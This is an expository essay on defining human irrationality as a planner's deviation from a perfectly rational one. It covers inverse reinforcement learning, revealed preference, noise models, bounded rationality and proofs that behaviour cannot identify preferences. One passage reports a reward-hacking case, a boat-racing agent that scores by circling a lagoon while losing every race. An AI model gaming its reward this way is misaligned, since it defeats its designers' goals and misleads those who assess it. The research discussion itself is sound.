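# Irrationality as deviation from a perfectly rational planner

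## Rewards, planners and the definition of irrationality

Decision theorists and many economists and computer scientists understand irrationality as a gap between what a person wants and what the person does about it. One way to model the gap is to explain behaviour using a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into action. In this model, the wants are neither rational nor irrational, and every error is in the planner. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) define irrationality as the planner's deviation from a perfectly rational one, and describe their definition as the most general available.

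Nobody can observe a planner or a reward function. Someone who stays up late may want sleep and fail to get it, or may care more about the evening than the morning. Economists face this ambiguity when they ask whether a pension scheme leaves employees better off, as do computer scientists when they build systems that learn what people want from their behavior.

### The parts of the model

The notation comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In their model, a person's environment consists of situations (which they call "states") and actions. The person takes one action in each situation, and that action and chance together determine the next situation. A policy, written π, specifies the action the person would take in every situation, including situations that never come up. A situation can include the person's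 whole history, so a policy can describe somebody who orders fish today only because they had meat yesterday.

A reward function, R, formally represents a person's preferences or values. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Armstrong and Mindermann keep these numbers between −1 and 1, which is harmless because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the person ranks their options.

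The planner, p, is the bridge between the two. It is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so that

p(R) = π

means "a person with planner p and reward function R behaves according to π". Everything about how the person reasons belongs in p, the good reasoning along with the bad. Armstrong and Mindermann's list of human shortcomings gives an idea of how much that is: time-inconsistency (going back on a plan merely because the moment has arrived), loss aversion (minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain), forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs.

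A perfectly rational planner returns, for every reward function, a policy with the highest expected total reward. The word "expected" is there because of chance: a rational person can still have bad luck. To put a number on how far a policy falls short, write V(π, R) for the total reward that a person can expect from following π, as R measures it, and V\*(R) for the most that any policy could bring. The regret of the policy is the difference:

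Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

A person can have high regret in this sense without noticing it, because it is not a feeling. Regret also depends on the reward function R, so the same behaviour can have zero regret under one reward function and high regret under another.

An observer has to infer p and R from π. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy when p(R) gives exactly that policy, which makes the pair one possible explanation of the person. Computer scientists call inferring R from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons to infer R rather than simply copy the person: a machine may need to outperform the people it learns from, or to work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do. But different preferences can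 produce the same behaviour, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, count this among the central difficulties of the field.

### The definition and the problem behind it

Gorman and Armstrong came to the question through artificial intelligence. They worry that a system trained on human behaviour will mistake people's errors for their values and then act to produce more of those errors, and they illustrate this danger with a simulated video recommender. To state the worry, they needed a notion of error that did not depend on any particular catalogue of biases. Informally, they describe irrationalities as ineffective attempts to achieve one's preferences. Formally, they define irrationality as "the deviation of the planner p from a perfectly rational planner".

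This definition of irrationality compares planners rather than policies. A planner maps every reward function to a policy, including reward functions the person does not have. A person's planner can therefore deviate from the rational one even when their behaviour is the best possible for the reward function they do have, because the two planners can still differ on other reward functions.

The wording also does not specify how to measure the deviation. Armstrong and Mindermann offer regret as one way to quantify a bias. This is a natural choice, but regret counts only errors that reduce reward under the person's own reward function.

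### Why choice once seemed to be enough

Gorman and Armstrong doubt that asking people about their hidden wants works, since people often do not say what they really want. Economists have long watched what people choose instead.

The practice of inferring preferences from choices, which came to be known as revealed preference, grew out of economists' discomfort with mental quantities. Nineteenth-century economists had explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them, but by the turn of the century Vilfredo Pareto was objecting that nobody could measure that pleasure. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of consumers, which claimed to have given up utility, still bore traces of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), his remedy was to define preference by choice, without reference to mental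 states. Preferring tea to coffee would then just mean taking tea when both are on offer. Most economists did not go that far. They still thought of preferences as something in the mind, but they continued to infer them from choices.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, set out three assumptions behind inferring a person's preferences from their choices: the person sees the options for what they are, their choices fit some ranking of those options, and that ranking is the same as the one in their head. Choices alone can confirm or refute only the second assumption. When a person picks one option from each menu, their choices fit a ranking if and only if removing options they didn't pick from any menu never changes their choice. For example, someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice should still pick tea if juice is removed.

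A person can pass this test without choosing what they prefer. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who has a clear idea of what would make them happy but always acts so as to be as unhappy as possible, perhaps because of a faulty rule of thumb. This person is perfectly consistent and passes the test on every menu, but the ranking their choices reveal is the exact reverse of their real one.

Its inventors call that case extreme, but milder ones are common. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. One of their examples is workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares. Surveys show that workers on average think this is less risky than investing in a diversified fund,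 so the choice probably reflects confusion at least as much as taste. Beshears and colleagues also report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Employees were free to join or stay out under both rules, so it is hard to read both sets of figures as a record of what they wanted. Beshears and colleagues attribute much of the difference to procrastination and to employees assuming that the default is a recommendation.

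An economist who relies on revealed preference takes p to be the rational planner and solves p(R) = π for the reward R. If the person's planner is different, the equation still has solutions, but the resulting R represents the person's mistakes as preferences.

### One evening, four explanations

Take a person who, late in the evening, can either watch a series or go to bed. Watching gives a reward of 3 tonight and costs 5 in tiredness tomorrow. Going to bed gives 0. Watching therefore comes to 3 − 5 = −2 in total, which is worse than bed. The person watches. (To bring the figures into Armstrong and Mindermann's range one can divide them all by 5, which changes no choice.)

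Most people would probably attribute this to short-sightedness. On that account, the person has these rewards and a planner that ranks actions only by tonight's reward. Since 3 is more than 0, the planner returns "watch". Armstrong and Mindermann call this a greedy planner. The best available total was 0 and the person got −2, so the regret is 2.

The short-sightedness need not be total. Beshears and colleagues use a standard model of present bias in which a person multiplies everything later than the present by a factor β, smaller than 1. They set β at one half and consider an investment that costs 4 at one moment and brings 6 at the next. Well in advance, the person halves both figures, values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1, and plans to make it. When the moment comes, the person halves only the benefit, gets −4 + 3 = −1, and backs out. With the same β, the viewer stays on the sofa, because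 watching is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, more than going to bed. Asked the day before, the viewer would value watching at 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and would sincerely promise an early night. With any β below 0.6, the viewer watches when the evening arrives.

Alternatively, the person may have chosen rationally. Suppose tiredness reduces this person's reward by only 1. Then watching has a total reward of 3 − 1 = 2, the rational planner returns "watch", and the regret is 0. Any mistake was made by the observer, who assumed that tiredness reduces the reward by 5.

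A planner that minimises total reward also fits the evening. With the original figures of 3 and −5, watching totals −2 and not watching totals 0, so it returns "watch". The regret is 2, the same as for the short-sighted planner. This is Rubinstein and Salant's self-defeating person again. Nobody would seriously propose it to explain a neighbour who likes television, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from prior beliefs about people, because the evening provides no evidence against it. Minimising a reward function is also the same as maximising its negative, so the self-defeating viewer behaves just like a rational one who dislikes the series (−3) and loves being tired (+5).

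The planner may also ignore rewards entirely and return "watch" whatever the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a planner indifferent. Rubinstein and Salant describe a similar case, in which someone choosing between two job candidates takes whichever file is on top of the pile, leaving an observer to conclude that the candidate was the better one. With the original rewards the viewer's regret is again 2, but any other rewards would fit equally well. This is a problem for the assumption, which Gorman and Armstrong make alongside their definition, that anyone who knows a person's planner and policy can deduce the reward function. Somebody who knew for certain that this planner always returns "watch" would learn nothing about what the viewer wants. Gorman and Armstrong concede that formal definitions do not guarantee the deduction, and they set aside preferences that could never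 affect action.

The behaviour is the same under all four explanations. The planners come apart only over reward functions that the person may not have:

| Planner | Watching gives 3 tonight, −5 tomorrow | Watching gives 3 tonight, −1 tomorrow | Watching gives −1 tonight, 4 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | bed | watch | watch |
| Short-sighted (tonight only) | watch | watch | bed |
| Minimising | watch | bed | bed |
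| Indifferent | watch | watch | watch |

By Gorman and Armstrong's definition, a planner is irrational if its row differs from the rational planner's, the top row, in any column. The short-sighted, minimising and indifferent planners are therefore all irrational. The indifferent planner agrees with the rational one in two of the three columns, and a person who had it and minded tiredness only a little would never do worse because of it. The observer sees one "watch" and does not know which row or column it came from.

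Random error is another possible explanation, and many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume it. They usually model the person as Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. With totals of −2 for watching and 0 for not watching, such a person would watch on about 12% of evenings. One late night could easily be a random error, but under this model the probability of ten in a row is less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore distinguish noise from bias, which is systematic error.

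Watching the person for longer can also rule out some of the other explanations. Suppose a duller series is on, worth only 0.5 tonight and just as tiring. The short-sighted viewer still watches, since 0.5 is more than 0. The rational viewer with a tiredness penalty of 1 goes to bed, since 0.5 − 1 is negative. If the person watches the dull series too, the observer can rule out that rational explanation. But an observer who wants to keep assuming the person is rational can lower the penalty to 0.4, which explains both evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some adjustment of this kind is always possible, even if the observer knows the person's entire policy.

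## What the most general definition includes, and the narrower alternatives

Gorman and Armstrong's definition does not depend on a list of biases, so it covers random slips and a lack of time to think as well as short-sightedness and false beliefs. It also covers any biases that psychologists have yet to discover.

The breadth of the definition matters most for failures that few people would call biases. For example, people can care about curing cancer and still fail to find a cure. A perfect planner whose reward function put a high value on a cure would find one, if one exists, given enough knowledge of biology and unlimited time to think. An observer who allows only for small errors would therefore have to conclude from people's failure that they care little about a cure. The most general definition also allows for the possibility that their planners are far from perfect. In *Impossibility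 of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs restrict inverse reinforcement learning, or rule it out, for any task that people don't find trivial.

Coercion is a more surprising inclusion. A policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has drugged the person, fed them propaganda or operated on their brain. Armstrong and Mindermann model this by making two copies of each situation. In one copy, nobody has interfered, and the person acts rationally on a reward function R. In the other, an outsider has forced on them the behaviour that best serves some different reward function, Rᵃ. Three explanations then fit everything the person does:

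- The person is rational throughout, and the interference changed what they want from R to Rᵃ.
- The person still wants R, but after the interference their planner returns the forced behaviour whatever they want.
- The interference changed the person's wants to Rᵃ and also disabled their planner, and by coincidence the forced behaviour is exactly what the new wants call for.

In the coincidence case, the person loses nothing, so their regret is zero. They are still irrational, because their planner would have produced the same behaviour if they had wanted something else. Similarly, a driver who turns left at every junction might happen to take the quickest way home. Those trips can't show whether the driver can navigate, because that depends on where they would have ended up with a different destination.

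An ordinary threat doesn't make a person irrational. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has compared losing it with being shot, and a perfectly rational planner would also hand it over. Coercion makes a person irrational only when it bypasses their planning, as a drug might.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an outsider overrides a person's reward function by putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. They note the awkward consequence that, because there is no natural default to compare with, an outsider who merely fails to help someone become perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They concede that their model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong goes further and argues that since everybody is physically vulnerable to brain surgery and to milder manipulation, anyone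 who is not "immortal and unchangeable" is in practice less than fully rational. If he is right, we learn almost nothing about a person from being told that they are irrational in this sense, and it is more useful to know how their planner deviates and by how much.

### What the definition leaves open

Gorman and Armstrong do not specify how much the perfectly rational planner knows. Suppose lunch at a café is worth 4, lunch at home is worth 1, and the walk to the café is worth −1. The café opens on 95% of days, and the person has no way of knowing that it is closed today. They go, because the expected value of going is 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8, which is more than the value of lunch at home. A planner with the same evidence would also have gone, so the regret is 0. Compared with a planner that knew about the closure and stayed at home, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2.

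Economists have traditionally chosen the better-informed planner. The "economic man" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to work out which is best. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar choice for a technical reason. In the simplest version of their model, people act on the present situation alone and cannot learn, so a fully rational planner must know from the start how each action leads to the next situation. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on economics, instead calls choices rational if rational preferences and beliefs govern them, so the walk to the café would count as rational.

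Either standard works for inferring what people want, as long as the observer accounts for what the person believed. If someone walks to a closed café thinking it is open, an observer who ignores that false belief and assumes a rational planner will wrongly infer that the person wanted to go to a closed café.

The definition also leaves open which decision theory the rational planner follows. Maximising expected reward is the usual choice, but people often violate it in a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first, they can have a million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. Write u(x) for the value of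 winning x million. Taking the certain million implies that

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking the 10% chance in the other choice implies the reverse. No values for the three prizes make both choices best.

Whether the Allais choices are a mistake depends on the benchmark. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a decision theory that permits them because it lets a rational person give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Maximizing expected reward can permit them too, if the reward function assigns less reward to winning nothing after turning down a certain million than to winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. In that case, the person wants to avoid disappointment and is planning correctly to do so.

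Decision theorists also disagree about what a perfectly rational planner would choose, so the same choice can be rational by one theory's standard and irrational by another's. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. Somebody who predicts people's choices very reliably has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if they expected the person to take both. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the $1 million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed box.

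The size of a deviation is just as unsettled, because a planner has a separate regret for every reward function and someone has to choose how to combine them. The late-night viewer's three reward functions gave watching 3 tonight and −5 tomorrow, 3 and −1, or −1 and 4. On these, the short-sighted planner has regrets of 2, 0 and 3, the minimising planner has 2, 2 and 3, and the indifferent planner, which always returns "watch", has 2, 0 and 0. Judged by worst case, the short-sighted planner is as bad as the minimising planner, since each has a maximum regret of 3. Judged by average, the indifferent planner is the best of the three at about 0.7, although it ignores what the person wants. That ranking depends on which reward functions are included. If another gives watching −3 tonight and −5 tomorrow, the indifferent planner has a regret of 8 on it and the short-sighted planner has none.

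Other measures can reverse the result. In one of their proofs, Armstrong and Mindermann compare the immediate reward of the action taken with the highest immediate reward available. By this measure, the short-sighted viewer, who takes a reward of 3 tonight, has no shortfall, while a rational viewer who goes to bed falls short by 3. They use it to study the complexity of explanations and don't propose it as a general measure.

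### Irrationality as inconsistent choice

Economists can look for contradictions among a person's choices instead of guessing what the person wants. In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat devised a numerical measure of such contradictions. Suppose a shopper buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, the shopper buys two units of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4), for a total of 10. When the prices are 2 and 1, the shopper buys (4, 2), again for 10. On each occasion the other bundle would have cost only 8. The shopper therefore chose each bundle when the other was cheaper, which no stable ranking on which more is better can explain.

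Afriat's efficiency index measures how much of the budget one has to ignore before the contradiction disappears. For a number e between 0 and 1, count a bundle x, bought at prices p, as preferred to another bundle y only if

e × (cost of x at p) ≥ (cost of y at p).

The index is the largest e for which the choices don't contradict each other. Here e × 10 has to fall to 8, so the index is 0.8. (At exactly 0.8 the choices imply indifference, which is allowed.) A fully consistent shopper has an index of 1, and 0.8 suggests that this one is wasting about a fifth of the budget.

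Afriat's index can be calculated without knowing the reward function, but anyone who makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score of 1. Rubinstein and Salant's person, who reliably chooses what makes them unhappy, would score 1, and so might someone with a firm false belief about how a food affects their health. The index can also be below 1 for a person who has made no mistake. The shopper with an index of 0.8 buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Someone who enjoys expensive things would do the same, and both purchases would be optimal under a reward function that included prices.

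Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found another way to detect irrationality without knowing the person's goal. They work on goal recognition, in which a computer program infers somebody's aim from the first part of what they do. One of their examples is a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a waste of effort for someone who wants eggs, so it proves nothing until the observer knows the goal. Heating the oven is useless for all three dishes. Masters and Sardina call one course of action o′ strictly less rational than another, o, if

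cost(o′, g) > cost(o, g) for every candidate goal g.

Behaviour fails Masters and Sardina's test only if it does worse for every candidate goal, whereas Gorman and Armstrong's definition counts a planner as irrational if it deviates on a single reward function. Masters and Sardina's test can identify a single act as irrational, but the result depends on which goals are listed. For example, a cook who heats the oven might fail the test if baking bread were left off the list. If the list included every possible goal, nothing would fail, since any behaviour is the best way to achieve something.

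### Irrationality as random error

Researchers who use the Boltzmann-rational model put every mistake down to chance. If Q(a) is the total reward that a person can expect after taking action a, the probability of taking it is

P(a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(λQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and λ measures how closely the person's choices follow their rewards. With λ = 0, the viewer who stands to lose 2 by watching would decide by the toss of a fair coin. The earlier figure of 12% of evenings assumed λ = 1, and with λ = 3 they would watch on about one evening in 400. As λ grows, the person approaches perfect rationality.

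The formula is convenient because a single number, λ, describes how irrational somebody is. But λ and the rewards appear in it only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. A person who chooses almost at random between restaurants may have strong tastes and poor control over their choices, or may hardly care where they eat. Armstrong and Mindermann find this ambiguity in an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues with simulated diners, where small differences in reward between restaurants can be mistaken for a high level of noise.

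Random behaviour need not be a mistake, either. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how different fields use the word "rational", points out that reinforcement learning programs deliberately take random actions to find out what they lead to. A diner who tries an unknown restaurant may be doing the same.

The larger problem is systematic error, as the Allais choices show. Under expected reward, the difference in value between the two options is the same in both choices, 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0). A Boltzmann-rational person would therefore take the option whose only prize is a million equally often in both. Some people would switch between the choices by accident, but equally many would switch in each direction, so noise can't explain a tendency to switch mostly one way.

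Masters and Sardina found that a widely used Boltzmann-type formula, by Ramirez and Geffner, for guessing where somebody is going can also mislead an observer by becoming more confident when behaviour becomes erratic. In their example, a walker on a grid with three possible destinations heads straight for one of them but, partway there, walks in a loop back to the same spot. The loop raises the probability of that destination from about 97% to 98%. With a setting that allows for more noise, the probability rises from 42% to 47% after one loop and 48% after two. A loop adds the same length to the journey whatever the destination, and once all the journeys look long, the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Masters and Sardina's replacement formula keeps the ranking of the destinations but brings their probabilities closer together as the behaviour gets worse.

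Other researchers keep the noise and build particular biases into the Bellman equation, which a rational planner uses to weigh immediate reward against later reward. Their models are more precise but cover only the biases the researchers have thought of.

### Irrationality when thinking has a cost

A perfect planner can think without using any time or effort. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s, thought this was the wrong standard for human beings. According to Daston's *Simon and the Sirens* (2015), he grew increasingly critical of economists' assumptions that people know everything that could happen, have precise probabilities and rank all their options perfectly. Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they set a level that is good enough and take the first option that reaches it.

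Some economists make a related complaint about behavioural economics. One argues in the magazine Works in Progress that the field has collected a long list of deviations from a model everyone knows to be false, and now needs a better model, as astronomers once needed to put the sun at the centre. The complaint applies to anyone who uses the rational planner to describe people. But Gorman and Armstrong use the planner only as a point of comparison, so it doesn't have to resemble anyone. Still, predicting what a person will do next would require a theory of how people actually plan, because knowing that they deviate from the rational planner isn't enough.

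Bounded optimality is an attempt at a fairer benchmark. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain it by contrast with a program that would eventually find the best choice but might find it too late to be of use. A chess program that searches every possible continuation is of that kind. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compare whole programs instead, given the machine that has to run them:

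l\* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here V is the expected reward from running program l on machine M in environment E, and "argmax" means the program for which this is highest. A program that plays decent chess within the time limit beats one that would play perfectly but runs out of time. Finding the best program is very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

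The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply a similar idea to people under the name of resource rationality. In simplified form, the best way of thinking h\* is

h\* = argmax ( E[reward from h] − E[cost of thinking with h] ),

over all the ways of thinking h that a person's brain can carry out. Consider someone choosing a phone contract who values an hour of their time at £12. Taking the first decent contract saves £30 and takes ten minutes, for a net gain of £28. Comparing every contract saves £40 but takes three hours, for a net gain of £4. The person who takes the first decent contract has lost £10 by the standard of a perfect planner and nothing by the standard of resource rationality. If the savings were ten times as large, comparing everything would win by £364 to £298, and the same hasty habit would count as irrational.

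Simon would probably not have been satisfied, because this is still optimisation with an added penalty. But the new benchmark changes what counts as an error. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Bounded Rationality* classes bounded rationality as a type of rationality, not irrationality, because it aims to explain why some behaviour is the best a limited agent can do. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that many biases might be optimal in this way, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. However, they knew of no practical algorithms for such planners and reported that researchers consider the problem extremely hard.

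Resource rationality also has two difficulties in principle. First, deciding how long to think takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision, so the analyst has to stop somewhere and ignore the time taken by any further thinking. Second, the analyst has to decide which features of a person are limits and which are errors. If every quirk of a brain counts as a limit, the only program it can run is the one it does run, and everybody is perfectly rational. Resource rationality is informative only when the analyst fixes the limits, such as the speed of thought or the size of working memory, before looking at the behaviour.

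### Irrationality as a sum of money

Governments that tax sugary drinks or subsidise pensions need to know how large people's errors are in money. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix answer with what they call the behavioural wedge. For a good with price q, it is

τ = q − u′/v,

where u′ is the benefit that one more unit really brings the buyer and v is the benefit of one more pound. Dividing one by the other gives the unit's real worth in pounds. A perfectly rational buyer keeps buying until the last unit is worth exactly its price, so the wedge is 0. If someone pays £2 for a last drink that is really worth £1.20 to them, counting the later effects on their health, the wedge is £0.80. Should the buyer overvalue every drink by that amount, a tax of £0.80 would make them stop where the real worth of the last drink equals the £2 that it cost before tax.

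Regret is never negative, but the wedge is positive for things people buy too much of and negative for things they buy too little of, such as pension savings in many cases. The government can calculate it without knowing whether a buyer is short-sighted, misinformed or inattentive. In this respect the wedge is as general as Gorman and Armstrong's definition. It is much narrower in another, because it measures the error on one more unit for a person with particular wants. A planner that fails only for other wants has a wedge of 0.

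The difficulty is finding u′, what the drink is really worth to the buyer, because the buyer's willingness to pay £2 is no longer evidence of it. Farhi and Gabaix's formula gives the size of the error only if the true reward function is already known, so an observer who has only the behaviour to go on cannot use it.

### Five cases compared

Familiar cases can be irrational under one definition but not another. For example, a chess player who is short of time may overlook a winning move. This is irrational under the most general definition, because a perfect planner would have played the move. It may not be irrational under a narrower definition that allows for the player's limits, since the player may have had no better way to spend the last minute.

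Hyperbolic discounting is closely related to the late-night viewer's present bias. In a simple version, a person divides the value of anything due in t days by 1 + t. They take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is only 55. Yet they prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. After 30 days, they will prefer the £100. Choices made on any one day fit a single ranking of dated sums, so an observer can detect the inconsistency only by comparing choices made on different days.

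The Allais choices also pass a simple consistency test, because they come from two different menus and a single ranking of the four gambles fits both. They fail only if the benchmark also requires maximizing expected reward. In the table, the reasonable false belief is that the café is open, and the coerced act is one that a drug caused without any planning by the person.

| Case | Deviation of the planner | Inconsistent choice | Noise only | Resource rationality | Behavioural wedge |
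|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess blunder | Irrational | Not on the evidence of one move | A random slip | Irrational only if more thought was possible and worth its cost | Only if the game has a money value |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Irrational | Only across different days | No place for it; repeated errors look like wants | Irrational unless it saves enough thought | An error, if long-run wants are the standard |
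| Allais choices | Irrational if the benchmark is expected reward from money alone | Consistent | Cannot explain a switch that mostly goes one way | Depends on whether a simpler rule saves enough effort | An error only if expected reward is the standard |
| Reasonable false belief | Irrational only if the benchmark knows the truth | Consistent | No place for it; looks like a slip or a want | Rational | An error, if the purchase is worth less than its price |
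| Coerced act | Irrational, even if the act happens to suit the person | Only if it conflicts with uncoerced choices | No place for it; looks like a slip or a want | Depends on whether the drug's effect counts as a limit | An error, if the act is worth less than it costs |

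## Proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann published the final version of their paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2018. They show that an observer can't work out what a person wants even if the observer knows the person's whole policy and how each action leads to the next situation. Such an observer can already predict everything the person will do, so they would learn nothing more by watching.

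Let π be any policy and R any reward function, and let p be the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function. Then p(R) = π, so p and R are a compatible pair. This holds for every R, so the policy rules out no reward function. For example, the viewer's late nights are consistent with a love of sleep, a hatred of sleep or a passion for stamps.

Behaviour does rule out some planners. A planner that returns "bed" for every reward function can't belong to someone who watches. But any planner that returns π for at least one reward function remains possible, because it fits the behaviour when paired with that reward function.

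Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example in which the observer also knows how the agent works inside. The agent is programmed only to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. Perhaps it wants the first button pressed, and the switch is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants the second button pressed, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. Reading the program doesn't settle which of these is true, because nothing in it is labelled as a want.

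Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The first is harmless: rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same number to each, leaves a rational person's behaviour unchanged. The second is that a rational person's behaviour in one setting may fit several substantially different reward functions. An observer can tell those reward functions apart by watching the person in enough other settings, as we did for two of the explanations of the viewer's evening by offering a duller series. If the person may be irrational, watching them in more settings isn't enough, because an indifferent planner can return whatever they do there too.

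The same problem appears in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer needs

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The last factor is how probable each planner was to begin with, and behaviour doesn't supply it. Suppose two observers both think it equally likely that tiredness costs the viewer 5 or 1. One is 90% sure that the viewer is rational and gives the other 10% to the planner that minimises reward. When the viewer watches, this observer becomes 90% sure that tiredness costs 1. The other observer starts with the opposite odds on the planners and becomes 90% sure that it costs 5. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic, and ten more evenings of the same kind wouldn't bring them any closer. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is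 without an extra premise.

### How badly a helper can do

A friend, adviser or machine helping someone has to act without knowing that person's reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how safely anyone can do this. They study programs that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. One example is a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's imperfect behaviour takes the place of the faulty signal.

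Write σ for what the helper does. If every reward function is possible, then for any σ

max_R Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max_{σ′, R} Reg(σ′, R).

The helper's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst regret that any course of action could have. The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward that any course of action brings under R, m the lowest, and V the total that σ brings. Under R, the regret of σ is M − V. Under −R, the best available total is −m and σ brings −V, so the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the result.

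For example, suppose a helper controls the viewer's television, and watching is worth either −2 or +2 in total compared with bed. Always switching it off has a regret of 0 if watching is worth −2 and 2 if it is worth +2, and always leaving it on reverses these regrets. Tossing a coin minimises the worst-case expected regret, which is then 1 in both cases. A helper who picks one compatible reward function and maximises it risks a regret of M − m, because the true reward function might be the negative of the one chosen.

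The bound covers every reward function, including ones that nobody would attribute to a human, so it doesn't predict how well helpers do in practice. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection with the truth. They considered assuming that the signal is never far off, but all their examples violate that assumption. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

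### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

An observer could try to rule out the absurd explanations among these by preferring simpler ones, which is how researchers in other fields usually get around this kind of impossibility result. One of the conference's reviewers thought Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was showing that this approach fails here, and advised them to put less emphasis on the regret bound, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

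Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A short program can print a million sevens in a row, so they have low complexity. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

No program can calculate K for every object. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to find and print the first text with a complexity above a million. Writing the number "a million" takes only about 20 bits and the rest of the second program has a fixed length, so for a large enough number the second program is much shorter than the complexity of the text it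 prints. This contradicts the definition of complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints the text. Nobody can therefore score explanations of a person one by one, but comparing them is still possible. If a short set of instructions turns one object into another, the second object is at most slightly more complex than the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann use this to compare all the compatible pairs with three that they call degenerate. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 for doing what the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. The degenerate pairs are:

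- the indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π;
- the greedy planner's negative, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π.

All three pairs yield π. The indifferent planner does so by definition. The greedy planner chooses the action with reward 1, which in each situation is only the action the person takes. The last pair reverses every sign twice, which leaves the policy unchanged.

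None of these pairs can be much more complex than any other explanation. Start with any compatible pair (p, R), including the one that a sensible judge of people would choose. Apply p to R to get π. Then write "return π whatever the reward" and attach a reward of 0, or write "1 for doing what π does" and attach the greedy planner. In an ordinary programming language each of these steps is short. If c is the most that they add in total, then

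K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R).

The simplest compatible pair is one of those on the right, so the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

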